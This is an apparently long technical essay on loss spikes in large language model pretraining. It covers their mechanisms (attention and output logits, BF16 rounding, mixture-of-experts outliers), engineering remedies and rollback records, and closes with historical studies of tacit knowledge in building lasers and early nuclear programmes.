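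Wortsman and colleagues showed that the same failure appears in small models at high learning rates, where studying it takes little compute. Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model with QK-norm trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Every run in which the largest attention logit passed about 10,000 diverged. The researchers extrapolated the largest logit from smaller models and predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model without QK-norm would pass this threshold at a learning rate of 0.01, and the model did diverge when they trained it.

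Large logits could have been a symptom of some other problem, so Wortsman and colleagues also forced the attention logits of a 10-million-parameter model to chosen sizes. The loss got worse when the logits were around 1,000. At 10,000, it was higher than that of a much simpler model with no attention layers. This makes attention-logit growth the best understood of these mechanisms. However, they studied slow divergence, not sudden spikes, and QK-norm may do little to prevent spikes.

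### Output logits that drift

A run can also fail at its last layer, after looking healthy for most of its length. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, explain how. The output layer is a table $E$ with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies it by its final internal state $h$ to get the output logits, $z = Eh$. The gradient for row $i$ is $(p_i - y_i)h$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Since the $p_i$ and the $y_i$ each add up to one,

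$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,h = (1-1)\,h = 0$$

Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the rows therefore sum to zero, and the average row never changes. With AdamW they generally don't, because it divides each row's gradient by that row's recent gradient size. For example, a vocabulary of three tokens might have gradients of $-0.6$, $0.5$ and $0.1$, which sum to zero. If the recent sizes are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05, the last being small because that token is rare, division gives $-1$, $1$ and $2$, which sum to 2. The average row moves a little at every step, and the average logit drifts with it.

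In exact arithmetic the drift would not matter. Adding the same number $c$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

But BF16 stores only two or three significant digits, so the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. The gap is 0.125 between 16 and 32, and 1 between 128 and 256. The next table shows what happens to two tokens whose logits should be 2 and 2.4 as the average logit drifts downward.

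| Drift | BF16 gap | Logits as stored | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 2 and 2.406 | 40% and 60% |
| −20 | 0.125 | −18 and −17.625 | 41% and 59% |
| −200 | 1 | −198 and −198 | 50% and 50% |

After a drift of 200, the model no longer gives the second token a higher probability than the first. Software usually subtracts the largest logit before computing probabilities, but that doesn't help because the difference between the two logits is already lost.

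Chen and colleagues tested this on models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They raised the learning rates to provoke failures and used QK-norm throughout to rule out attention logits as the cause. They trained some 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the standard compute-optimal amount. Two of these runs, with different learning rates, had nearly identical losses for most of training. Then the loss in the run with the higher rate stopped falling and rose steadily until the end. Chen and colleagues call such late failures "time-bomb spikes", although they are divergences in the sense used here. Shorter test runs can end before the failure appears, so settings that seem stable in them can still make a long run diverge.

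To test whether rounding caused the divergence, they trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. FP32 is a 32-bit format with far smaller gaps between representable numbers. The table shows how many of the five runs diverged for each combination, and a dash marks a combination without results.

| Learning rate | FP32 | Weights stored in FP32, multiplied in BF16 | BF16 throughout |
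|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 | 4 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Large runs normally use the middle setting. The output logits grew in both the BF16 and FP32 runs, but the FP32 runs stayed stable, so growth without coarse rounding was not enough to cause a failure. In the BF16 runs, the rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before each divergence.

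Computing the output layer in FP32 is the most direct remedy, but it is slow, and it doubles the memory for what is often the largest array in training. Google introduced a cheaper one, z-loss, while training PaLM. It adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\,(\log Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{z_i}, \qquad \lambda = 10^{-4}$$

A drift of 200 in all the logits changes $\log Z$ by 200. If $\log Z$ started at zero, the penalty adds 4 to the loss, about twice the final loss of Foreman's small model. A drift of 20 adds only 0.04. The penalty therefore hardly affects a healthy model but becomes severe long before the logits reach the hundreds.

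Another approach is to subtract the average row from every row of the output layer after each step. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that this changes the model's probabilities, loss and gradients only through rounding, so any benefit must come from smaller rounding errors. As a third option, Chen and colleagues propose using momentum SGD for the output layer only. Momentum SGD is plain gradient descent with a running average of the gradients. It doesn't divide by a row's recent gradient size, so the rows stay in balance.

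Z-loss, centering and momentum SGD each prevented the late divergence in all five runs of the 28-million-parameter models. In a less stable type of 404-million-parameter model, momentum SGD reached a loss of 3.17 at a learning rate of 0.3, while AdamW diverged with or without the other two remedies. Momentum SGD also prevented divergence when the output layer was in BF16 throughout, but the model learned more slowly and finished with a noticeably higher loss.

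Errors in the gradient calculation may do part of the damage that Chen and colleagues attribute to the logits. One of their own experiments used a corrected loss calculation, written by Barron and colleagues, that avoids rounding errors in the gradient but not in the logits. With the normal precision setting, none of the runs that used it diverged within 16 billion tokens, even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing. With BF16 throughout, the correction only delayed the divergence.

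Their long runs also used no weight decay, and they found that weight decay delays this kind of failure. Wortsman and colleagues had seen the same output-layer divergence in models as small as 2.4 million parameters trained without weight decay, and found that weight decay prevented it in the larger models they tried. Most real runs use weight decay, so they are probably less likely to diverge this way than these experiments suggest.

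A similar rounding problem can occur inside attention. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) describes a 450-million-parameter model that trained normally for 25 billion tokens. Its gradient norm then grew a thousandfold, and its loss ended 0.2 higher than with FP32 attention. The gradients of each row of attention logits should add up to zero, but rounding them to BF16 leaves a small remainder. As a result, the average key no longer cancels out of the gradient for the queries. The error grows late in training, when keys are large and attention is concentrated on few tokens. The model used FlashAttention-3, a widely trusted package, and a corrected version takes 4.7% more time per step.

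### One bad batch

Chen and colleagues also studied fast spikes that recover, using models with 162 million parameters. A handful of tokens accounted for most of each spike. At the peak of one, the model had to predict the rest of "Commandery" after "Command", and it put nearly all its probability on the unrelated ending "ible". The loss on that token was 610, whereas guessing at random among the model's 50,000 tokens would have given about 11. When they replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss on the same target fell to 12.7. The text was fine, but the model had become so unstable that one ordinary word could produce an absurd prediction.

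They then tried to prevent the spikes by removing what triggered them. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses eliminated the visible spikes, but the model learned less well. Skipping every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above its recent level, and restoring the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier, only postponed the next spike.

This is consistent with Google's experience with PaLM, where spikes did not come back after Google skipped the batches around them. Google restarted from about 100 steps before each spike instead of one or two, which gave the model more time to leave the vulnerable state. PaLM also spiked many times over the whole run, so skipping batches removed individual spikes but did not make the model less prone to them.

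Changing the model's design worked better. Most language models contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. In five pairs of otherwise identical runs, every model without learnable scale factors in these layers had fast spikes, and every model with them trained smoothly. Many current models have these factors, but some developers leave them out.

### Outliers in mixture-of-experts models

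Mixture-of-experts models have an additional weak point. A router gives each token $x$ a score for every expert (one of the sub-networks), picks the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores:

$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} p_i(x)\,\text{FFN}_i(x)$$

Here $\text{FFN}_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a Chinese laboratory's trillion-parameter models, reports that loss spikes consistently came with outliers (extremely large values) in the mixture-of-experts layers, and that routing appeared to make the outliers worse.

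The design of the experts helps to explain where such values come from. Most use a formula called SwiGLU,

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

in which $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model in which the outputs of a few experts blew up while the others stayed normal. The two lists, taken separately, were no larger in the bad experts than in the good ones. The way their entries line up probably matters more. The lists $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$ multiply to zero, but $(10, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$ give 100 in the first place, although all of these lists are the same size. This also means that keeping the weights small, as weight decay does, is no protection. The Step team preferred to clip the experts' internal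 values directly, which hardly affects a healthy expert because its values rarely reach the limit.

How routing amplifies outliers is less clear. *Grouter* (2026) compared several routing methods and found that standard learned routers produced frequent large spikes in the gradient norm, while a router prepared in advance produced none. The proposed explanation is that a learned router occasionally sends an expert a kind of token it has rarely been trained on, and the resulting gradient disrupts what the expert has learned. If so, AdamW would make the disruption worse, because $v$ adapts slowly and would still be small for an expert that had been receiving small gradients.

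But HashLayer, one of the methods with frequent spikes, also uses a fixed assignment, based on a hash of each token. So fixing the assignment is not enough to prevent spikes, and which tokens are grouped together seems to matter. The spikes in this comparison were also in the gradient norm, not the loss, and Molybog and colleagues found that a jump in the gradient norm does not always lead to a loss spike.

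Large router scores, like large attention logits, put nearly all the weight on one option. A standard precaution is to apply a version of z-loss to the router's scores. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, combines it with a second penalty that encourages the router to use all experts equally. Neither penalty limits the values inside an expert.

### Which mechanism is at work in a large run?

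Engineers have seen most of these problems in large models. Output logits drifted in PaLM, attention logits grew in the 22-billion-parameter vision model, layers nearly froze in Meta's 546-billion-parameter model, and outliers appeared in the experts of DeepSeek's models. But no team could afford to repeat such a run with only one thing changed, so these observations can't establish causes.

The controlled experiments used much smaller models, often at learning rates that nobody would use in practice. The precision tests used a rate of 0.1, about 800 times the peak rate for OPT-175B. Small models tolerate higher rates, so this comparison exaggerates the difference, but the gap is still very large. The evidence that BF16 rounding causes late divergence in the output layer comes entirely from small models, mostly at raised rates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply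 to spikes that arise naturally in larger models. Molybog and colleagues warned in 2023 that a spike reproduced in a small model may have a different cause from one in a large model. The successful prediction by Wortsman and colleagues is the best evidence that small models can be informative, though it concerned one mechanism and only the next size up.

Current large runs still have spikes that nobody has explained. *K2-Horizon* counted spikes in all its models by comparing each step's loss with its recent history. In an earlier model from the same group, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the new model most similar to it, which has 32 billion parameters, only 52% did, not far from the 40% that an even spread would give. Late spikes put more of the run at risk, and short trial runs will miss them.

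The team also found that the gradient norm gave little warning of a spike. In Foreman's trials, it gave only one step of warning. Records from Meta's 546-billion-parameter model suggest a reason. Just before a spike, gradients grew in the early layers but shrank in the rest, so a single norm for the whole model could hide the change. Separate norms for each layer might give an earlier signal, but in that model the signal came only one step before the spike.

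Researchers also disagree about whether every spike is a problem. Bai and colleagues classify spikes in small transformers as neutral, benign, malignant or catastrophic, and suggest that some may occur when the model moves to a different region of the loss surface. Nobody can yet reliably tell these types apart during a spike, which is when an engineer has to decide whether to stop the run.

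## What do engineers do about loss spikes, and does it work?

When the loss jumps, an engineer can wait for it to recover, skip some text, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or change the model or its settings. Several teams have published records of what they tried.

### Going back and skipping text

Google's engineers dealt with loss spikes while training PaLM in 2022 by going back about 100 steps and skipping a few hundred batches of text. *COPUS* (2026), a study of changing the batch size during training, reports roughly 20 spikes in that run, while Molybog and colleagues report dozens.

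The skipped batches did no harm when the model was later trained on them from a different checkpoint, so skipping them must have worked by avoiding a bad combination of text and weights. On a fully deterministic system, replaying the same batches from the same checkpoint would reproduce the spike, so engineers have to change something, and the text is the easiest thing to change.

The loss often recovers from a spike without intervention. Meta's engineers used the same method on their 546-billion-parameter model, but the loss recovered from most spikes without it, within about a dozen steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores almost to the level of random guessing. *K2-V2* (2025), on a 70-billion-parameter model, draws the same distinction.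 Its team let narrow spikes pass, however high, and returned to an earlier checkpoint only for wide ones, because every restart uses computing time.

### How K2-Horizon counted its spikes

The *K2-Horizon* team published a much fuller record in November 2026, covering six models. It used a measure from K2-V2 that compares each loss $y_t$ with its recent history:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\ \text{MAD}_t}$$

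Here $m_t$ is the median loss over a window as long as 1% of the run, and $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the losses in that window and the rolling median. A few extreme values barely change a median, so a spike has little effect on the baseline. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the losses follow a normal distribution. A spike starts when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends when $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps. With normally distributed losses, $z_t$ would exceed 5 by chance less than once in a million steps.

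The test is sensitive. In one example, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a $z_t$ of about 15. At that point in the run, a rise of 0.06 would have counted as a spike. But this kind of test can miss a loss that rises and stays high, because the median eventually rises too. For this reason, *EnergyCal* (2026), a study of spikes in mixture-of-experts models, also reports the final loss.

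The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, trained in two phases on different mixes of text. In the table, "kept" spikes occurred during training that led to the final model, and "discarded" spikes occurred on branches the team abandoned when it resumed from a checkpoint.

| Model | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
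|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B, mixture-of-experts | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

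In phase 1, 184 of the 375B model's 267 spikes were on discarded branches, so the finished model's loss curve shows fewer than a third of the spikes. Some of the 184 were repeats of the same problem, because a resumed run that spikes again at the same step adds another spike to the count.

The 7B and 32B models in the table trained on the same batches in the same order, but the 7B model had 509 spikes and the 32B model had 105. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and had 226 and 33 spikes. The text therefore can't explain most of the spikes, which fits Google's test with PaLM. The smaller model in each pair had more spikes, so bigger models don't always spike more, although they did in Meta's four runs.

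The team credits a change to the normalization layers with making training more stable. After ordinary rescaling, no value in a list of $d$ numbers can exceed $\sqrt d$, which is 64 for the 7B model. Rescaling the list in four separate groups lowers that limit to 32. But the 7B model still needed 43 rollbacks with this change, while the 0.9B model needed three without it.

### The monitor and its thresholds

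During the 375B run, a program read the loss log every 30 minutes. If five losses in a row were above 0.95 and the highest was above 0.99, the program only sent a message. If ten losses in a row were above 0.97 and the highest was above 1.2, it stopped the run and resumed from the last checkpoint before the trouble began. The team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps.

Most spikes were too short to trigger a restart. Half of the phase-1 spikes in the final history lasted four steps or fewer. The restart rule was meant for events like the one at step 84,114, when the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still above normal more than 400 steps after the spike began. The team then rolled the run back about 2,000 steps, further than the monitor would have, and it passed the same point without a spike. In all, the team rolled the 375B model back 40 times, 35 of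 them after a spike.

Fixed thresholds stop working when the normal loss changes. In phase 2, with the new mix of text, the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps and still averaged 0.98 over the last 1,000. Under the old thresholds, almost any ten steps would have met the first condition, and a single loss above 1.2 would have been enough to stop the run. The team warns that engineers must reset the thresholds in such cases. A monitor based on $z_t$ would have adjusted automatically.

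To measure how much warning the gradient norm gave, the team estimated how the odds of a spike depended on the norm in the preceding steps. They found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. When the norm over those steps was one standard deviation above average, the odds rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2. At most about one step in 800 started a spike in phase 1, so even at three standard deviations above average, the chance at any given step would be below 1%, and an alarm would nearly always be false. The team adds that the norm rises so late that the rise may already be part of the spike.

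### Forty attempts from one checkpoint

Automatic recovery failed near the end of phase 1. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, which is worse than the 12.4 a model would get by guessing at random from its vocabulary. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at almost the same place. Of the ten runs resumed from that checkpoint, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

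The engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the trouble spot normally. Four later runs also passed it after resuming at step 199,500, presumably from the checkpoint the new branch had saved there. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than 40 times, but it got past the last spike only after a rollback to step 200,000.

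The rule for choosing a checkpoint helps explain the loop. The monitor returns to the last multiple of 250 steps, however close that is to the spike. That was about 40 steps before the spike in the first case and only about 20 in the second. The run then read the same batches again in almost the same state, and PaLM's history suggests that spikes recur under just these conditions. Longer replays probably worked because tiny rounding differences had hundreds or thousands of steps to grow, so the weights were different by the time the run reached the same text. Google's engineers avoided the problem by skipping batches.

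The K2 team deliberately set no limit on retries. Repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back. Not going back far enough wastes another attempt, and going back too far discards good training, but the engineer has little evidence to guide the choice. Meta's OPT-175B team could look for a checkpoint with a healthy loss scale, but BF16 runs generally have no loss scale, and the K2 team doesn't explain why it chose step 196,000 or step 200,000.

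A program could have done most of this work by following a simple rule. After each failure, it would go back twice as far, starting one checkpoint before the latest, then two, four, eight and 16. It would have gone back to step 200,000 on its second try at the second trouble spot, and to step 195,500 on its fifth try at the first. If the first four tries there had failed and the fifth had worked, the program would have replayed about 7,900 steps in total, compared with about 3,500 for an engineer who went straight to step 196,000. The engineer's choice would then have saved about 4,400 steps, or 2% of phase 1.

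Waiting for an engineer also delays training. Each of the 40 failed attempts lost only about 20 steps, but required stopping and reloading a 375-billion-parameter model. If each had also waited for the monitor's next half-hourly check, about 15 minutes on average, the waiting alone would have taken about ten hours.

### Why the spikes came late

Most of K2-V2's loss spikes came early, especially in the first 20% of training. Its learning rate fell steadily after a short warm-up. For five of the six K2-Horizon models, the learning rate instead stayed at its peak until the end of pretraining and fell only in mid-training. The K2 team suggests that a falling learning rate suppresses late spikes, and that these models kept spiking because theirs stayed constant.

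The other records mostly support this idea. The 0.9B model was the only one in the new family with a falling learning rate, and 91% of its spikes came in the first 40% of the run, compared with 43% to 67% for the others. During the later stages of the 375B model's mid-training, when the learning rate was a tenth of its peak, no spike reached a $z_t$ of 6. But the 0.9B model was also by far the smallest, and mid-training used different text, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the learning rate.

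The trouble near step 200,000 also makes the 375B model's phase-1 spikes look later than they otherwise would. If about 45 of the attempts there ended in a spike, excluding those spikes would raise the share of spikes that came early from 49% to about 60%.

The K2-V2 team had also prepared for early spikes. Small trials had shown that spikes became more common when a quantity called the averaging timescale was badly chosen:

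$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta\,\lambda\,D}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size in tokens, $D$ is the total number of training tokens, $\eta$ is the peak learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The team chose a $\tau$ of 0.107, which means that weight decay makes an update's effect fade over roughly a tenth of the run. An engineer who adjusted only the learning rate would unintentionally change $\tau$ too.

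Between the 375B model's two phases, the team kept the weights but discarded AdamW's running averages, switched to a new mix of text and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. Rollbacks then fell from 13.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 steps. The cause could be the fresh averages, the new text or the model being further into training, but the record isn't enough to separate their effects.

### Skipping one step, or changing the model

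Skipping a single bad step uses less compute than returning to an earlier checkpoint. When the Ling team's program detects a spike, it discards that step's update and mixes the batch at random into later ones, so the model still trains on the text. The team reports a smoother loss curve and steadily improving test scores, but says spikes are difficult to eliminate completely.

Skipping a batch when the loss jumps may be too late. The loss at each step depends on the weights produced by earlier updates, so the harmful update may already be in the model. This would explain why skipping batches only postponed spikes for Chen and colleagues, who describe such filtering as treating the symptom.

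Marin, an open project that publishes its training records, had a similar experience with a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. Its engineers tightened gradient clipping, skipped steps with unusual losses or gradients, and limited the size of updates, but none of this made much difference. They tolerated the spikes as long as the loss recovered quickly, but after one spike the loss settled at a slightly higher level than before. Skipping the step that triggered it did not help. Switching to Muon, a newer optimizer, looked promising until the same shift happened a little later.

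They finally added QK-norm, which limits attention logits by rescaling the queries and keys. They added it mid-run, keeping the weights and AdamW's averages and warming the learning rate up again. The spikes stopped, and the model caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens, or roughly 200 steps, then did slightly better than before. This is only one run, but it suggests that QK-norm can prevent sudden spikes as well as the slow divergence researchers had tested it against. QK-norm is not always enough, since the models in which Chen and colleagues studied spikes already had it.

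Marin's engineers had known about QK-norm from the start but left it out because their trials with 22 billion and 70 billion parameters had run smoothly. According to their log, they thought it was a good idea but not necessary.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) also reports finding known remedies only after other changes failed. Its chemistry models had loss spikes and never recovered from them. Changing the tokenizer or the order of the data made no difference, more weight decay only delayed the spikes, and a much lower learning rate prevented them but gave a worse model. Two changes together solved the problem: placing the normalization layers before each block of the network instead of after it, and lowering $\beta_2$. Many developers of language models were already lowering $\beta_2$.

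### DeepSeek-V4's two remedies

DeepSeek's engineers found that loss spikes in their trillion-parameter models came back after rollbacks. They had traced the spikes to extremely large values in the mixture-of-experts layers, so they tried to break the link between those values and the router, and to limit the values directly. *DeepSeek-V4* describes both methods.

The first is Anticipatory Routing. Normally, the model uses its current weights $\theta_t$ both to process each token and to choose the token's experts. This method still uses $\theta_t$ to process the token but chooses the experts with older weights, $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$. To avoid keeping two sets of weights in memory, the software fetches each batch $\Delta t$ steps early, computes the routing with the weights at that step, and stores the result until the batch is used for training. If an update suddenly distorts the network,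 the distortion can't immediately change which experts receive which tokens.

Looking ahead in this way adds about 20% to the training time, so DeepSeek switches it on only after a spike. The software detects the spike, rolls the run back slightly, trains with the older routing for a while and then returns to normal. If the method were active for 5% of the run, it would add about 1% to the total time. The method also avoids the K2 team's problem of replaying the same steps under the same conditions, because the routing differs the second time.

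The second remedy is clamping, which limits the two lists of numbers that each expert multiplies together. DeepSeek keeps the entries of one list between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10 before it passes through the SiLU function, so no product can exceed 100 in magnitude. The second list needs no lower limit because SiLU never goes below about −0.28. DeepSeek used clamping throughout the training of both V4 models and reports no loss of quality.

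DeepSeek states that it doesn't fully understand why either method works. It also doesn't report how many spikes occurred with and without them. Since DeepSeek used the two together, an outside team can't tell whether it needs both.

### InfiX-V1 and rounding

*InfiX-V1* (2026) provides better evidence for clamping. InfiX, an AI developer, trained this 209-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 13.4 trillion tokens. The team added clamping mid-run, after obvious spikes had appeared. It first found the extreme values in a few experts in the last three layers. Ninety-nine percent of the values there were below 10, so the team set the limit at 16, which only outliers would reach. The loss rose briefly, fell quickly, and ended up below that of the same run without clamping. This is one of the few cases in which a team compared a large run with and without a remedy.

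The InfiX team also traced many spikes to rounding in BF16 and moved three small calculations to the more precise FP32 format. One of them encodes each token's position in the text, and doing this in BF16 caused noticeably more spikes early in training.

The second is the router's scores. In BF16, scores of 0.7001 and 0.7009 become the same number, so rounding can decide which expert a token goes to. The third is the count of how many tokens each expert has received, which the software uses to spread tokens evenly across experts. BF16 has no number between 256 and 258, so a count that rises one token at a time would stop at 256 because 257 rounds back down. These three calculations are such a small part of the total that doing them in higher precision barely slows training.

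The team also increased the batch size gradually, which it says helps stability. The K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 teams had to go back to earlier checkpoints, but InfiX reports that it never did, and that it never lowered the learning rate because of a spike. Growing the batch is not always harmless, though. In the experiments behind *COPUS*, spikes were most visible just after the batch grew, when the learning rate rose with it and AdamW adjusted too slowly. The loss recovered within a few steps each time.

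### Runs without visible spikes

DeepSeek reported that it trained V4's predecessor, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024 without an unrecoverable spike or a rollback. It balanced the load across V3's experts by adjusting a small bias for each one, instead of relying mainly on a penalty in the loss. This method can't fully explain the smooth run, because DeepSeek-V4 and InfiX-V1 also used it and had spikes.

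*Kimi K2* (2025) reports no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens of training. The Chinese company Moonshot trained this model, which has about a trillion parameters, using the Muon optimizer. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, with about equal strength in every direction, whereas AdamW scales each parameter's step separately. Models learn more from the same number of tokens with Muon, but Moonshot found that their attention logits grew out of control more often than with AdamW. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest logits soon passed 1,000.

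QK-norm was not an option. Kimi K2 uses a form of attention that saves memory by storing keys in compressed form, so the full keys that QK-norm would rescale are not available when the finished model runs. Moonshot's alternative, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each step, the software looks up the largest logit $S$ in each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer). If it exceeds a limit of 100, the software computes

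$$\gamma = \frac{100}{S}, \qquad W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_k$$

If the largest logit is 400, $\gamma$ is a quarter. The software halves both sets of weights, so the same text would give a logit of 100. Kimi K2's compressed attention needs a slightly different version because its heads share some key weights, which QK-Clip must not change. Only a few heads produced logits above the limit, so most of the model was unaffected. The largest logits stayed at the limit early on and fell below it on their own after about 30% of training.

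Moonshot calls the combination of Muon and QK-Clip MuonClip. Moonshot's published loss curve is unsmoothed, omits only the very beginning of the run, and shows no visible spikes. Having no visible spikes is a looser standard than the K2-Horizon count, in which a rise of 0.06 could qualify as a spike. Many of K2-Horizon's 977 kept spikes might not be noticeable on a curve of the whole run either. Still, Moonshot reports nothing like K2-Horizon's repeated failures near step 200,000.

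### Are spikes a solved problem?

Spikes now seem unlikely to ruin a large run. Every team described here finished its model, and in the worst episodes they lost thousands of steps out of hundreds of thousands. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, because companies rarely publish reports on models they abandoned.

Remedies have also spread from one team to another. InfiX took the idea of clamping from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. For the parameters they trained with AdamW, DeepSeek set the small constant $\epsilon$ to $10^{-20}$ and InfiX set it to $10^{-15}$, instead of the usual $10^{-8}$, which Molybog and colleagues suspected of freezing layers in Meta's largest model. Neither team explains its choice, but a smaller $\epsilon$ should help if that theory is right.

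But new designs keep bringing spikes back. DeepSeek's V3 trained smoothly, but its V4 was notably unstable. V4 was more than twice as large and had new attention layers, new connections between layers and a new optimizer, and DeepSeek had to find new remedies despite its experience. When Moonshot changed its optimizer, a known problem got worse, and its attention design ruled out the usual fix. The K2 team kept seeing spikes late into training after it changed the learning-rate schedule.

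It is still unsettled whether Muon makes training more stable. DeepSeek says it did, but Moonshot needed QK-Clip to use it safely, and Marin's attempt with it failed. Researchers were still proposing ways to stabilize it in autumn 2026. *Musec* (2026) limits the strongest directions in Muon's running average of the gradient, and *EnergyCal* adjusts Muon's updates in mixture-of-experts models. *EnergyCal* was compared with plain Muon in runs of 10,000 steps, which is far too short to catch late spikes like those in K2-Horizon.

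Reusing a proven design should lead to fewer surprises than changing several parts at once, but it doesn't guarantee a smooth run. K2-Horizon's developers copied the number of layers, width and attention layout of their 7B model from Qwen3-8B, an established Alibaba model, and still had to roll back training 43 times, more than for any other model in the family.

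## How much can a newcomer learn from documents and small trial runs?

K2-Horizon's developers could copy the layout of Qwen3-8B because Alibaba had published it, but a published design leaves out most of what its makers learned while training the model. Sociologists have studied this problem in other fields by following people who tried to build something difficult from other people's descriptions.

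### A laser nobody could build from papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, then a new and powerful gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in early 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them and later at five in North America.

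None of the people interviewed had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting unpublished reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had all visited or telephoned someone with a working laser, or hired people from a laboratory that had one. Even visits often weren't enough, because the hosts did not fully understand what made their own lasers work.

In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of building a laser from a circuit diagram. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire from there to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

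Instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

The main objection to drawing a general lesson from this is that the scientists withheld information. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains enough to prove you have done it, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. If the papers were incomplete on purpose, their readers' failures don't show that the know-how was impossible to write down. But secrecy can't explain everything. A scientist at the Canadian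 laboratory noticed that another group's laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer. People at the time thought this inductance was insignificant, so even someone willing to share everything would have left it out of a paper.

### Copying the atomic bomb

*Knowing Machines* includes a study of nuclear weapons design by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories and compared the histories of national programmes. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would lead the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

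Later programmes knew the bomb was possible, and some had much more information than that, but none was faster.

| Programme | Began | First test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | People who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
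| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Fragments left behind by Soviet advisers |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb, but the team's leader later said that information from a spy had not greatly reduced the experimental work. The British also meant to copy it but ended up with a different design, and they filled gaps in the explosive charges with adhesive tape. MacKenzie concludes that these programmes had to partly reinvent the bomb.

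The dates are weak evidence for this, as MacKenzie partly concedes. They include the time each country needed to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, a far bigger job than designing the weapon. Britain had by far the most personal contact with the original project but still took longer than the Soviet Union, probably because it gave the work fewer resources. All the foreign programmes also seem to have succeeded at their first test, which MacKenzie counts as evidence against his own view. The embarrassing early failures were at Livermore, a second American laboratory that could draw on Los Alamos's knowledge but chose to try a new kind of core.

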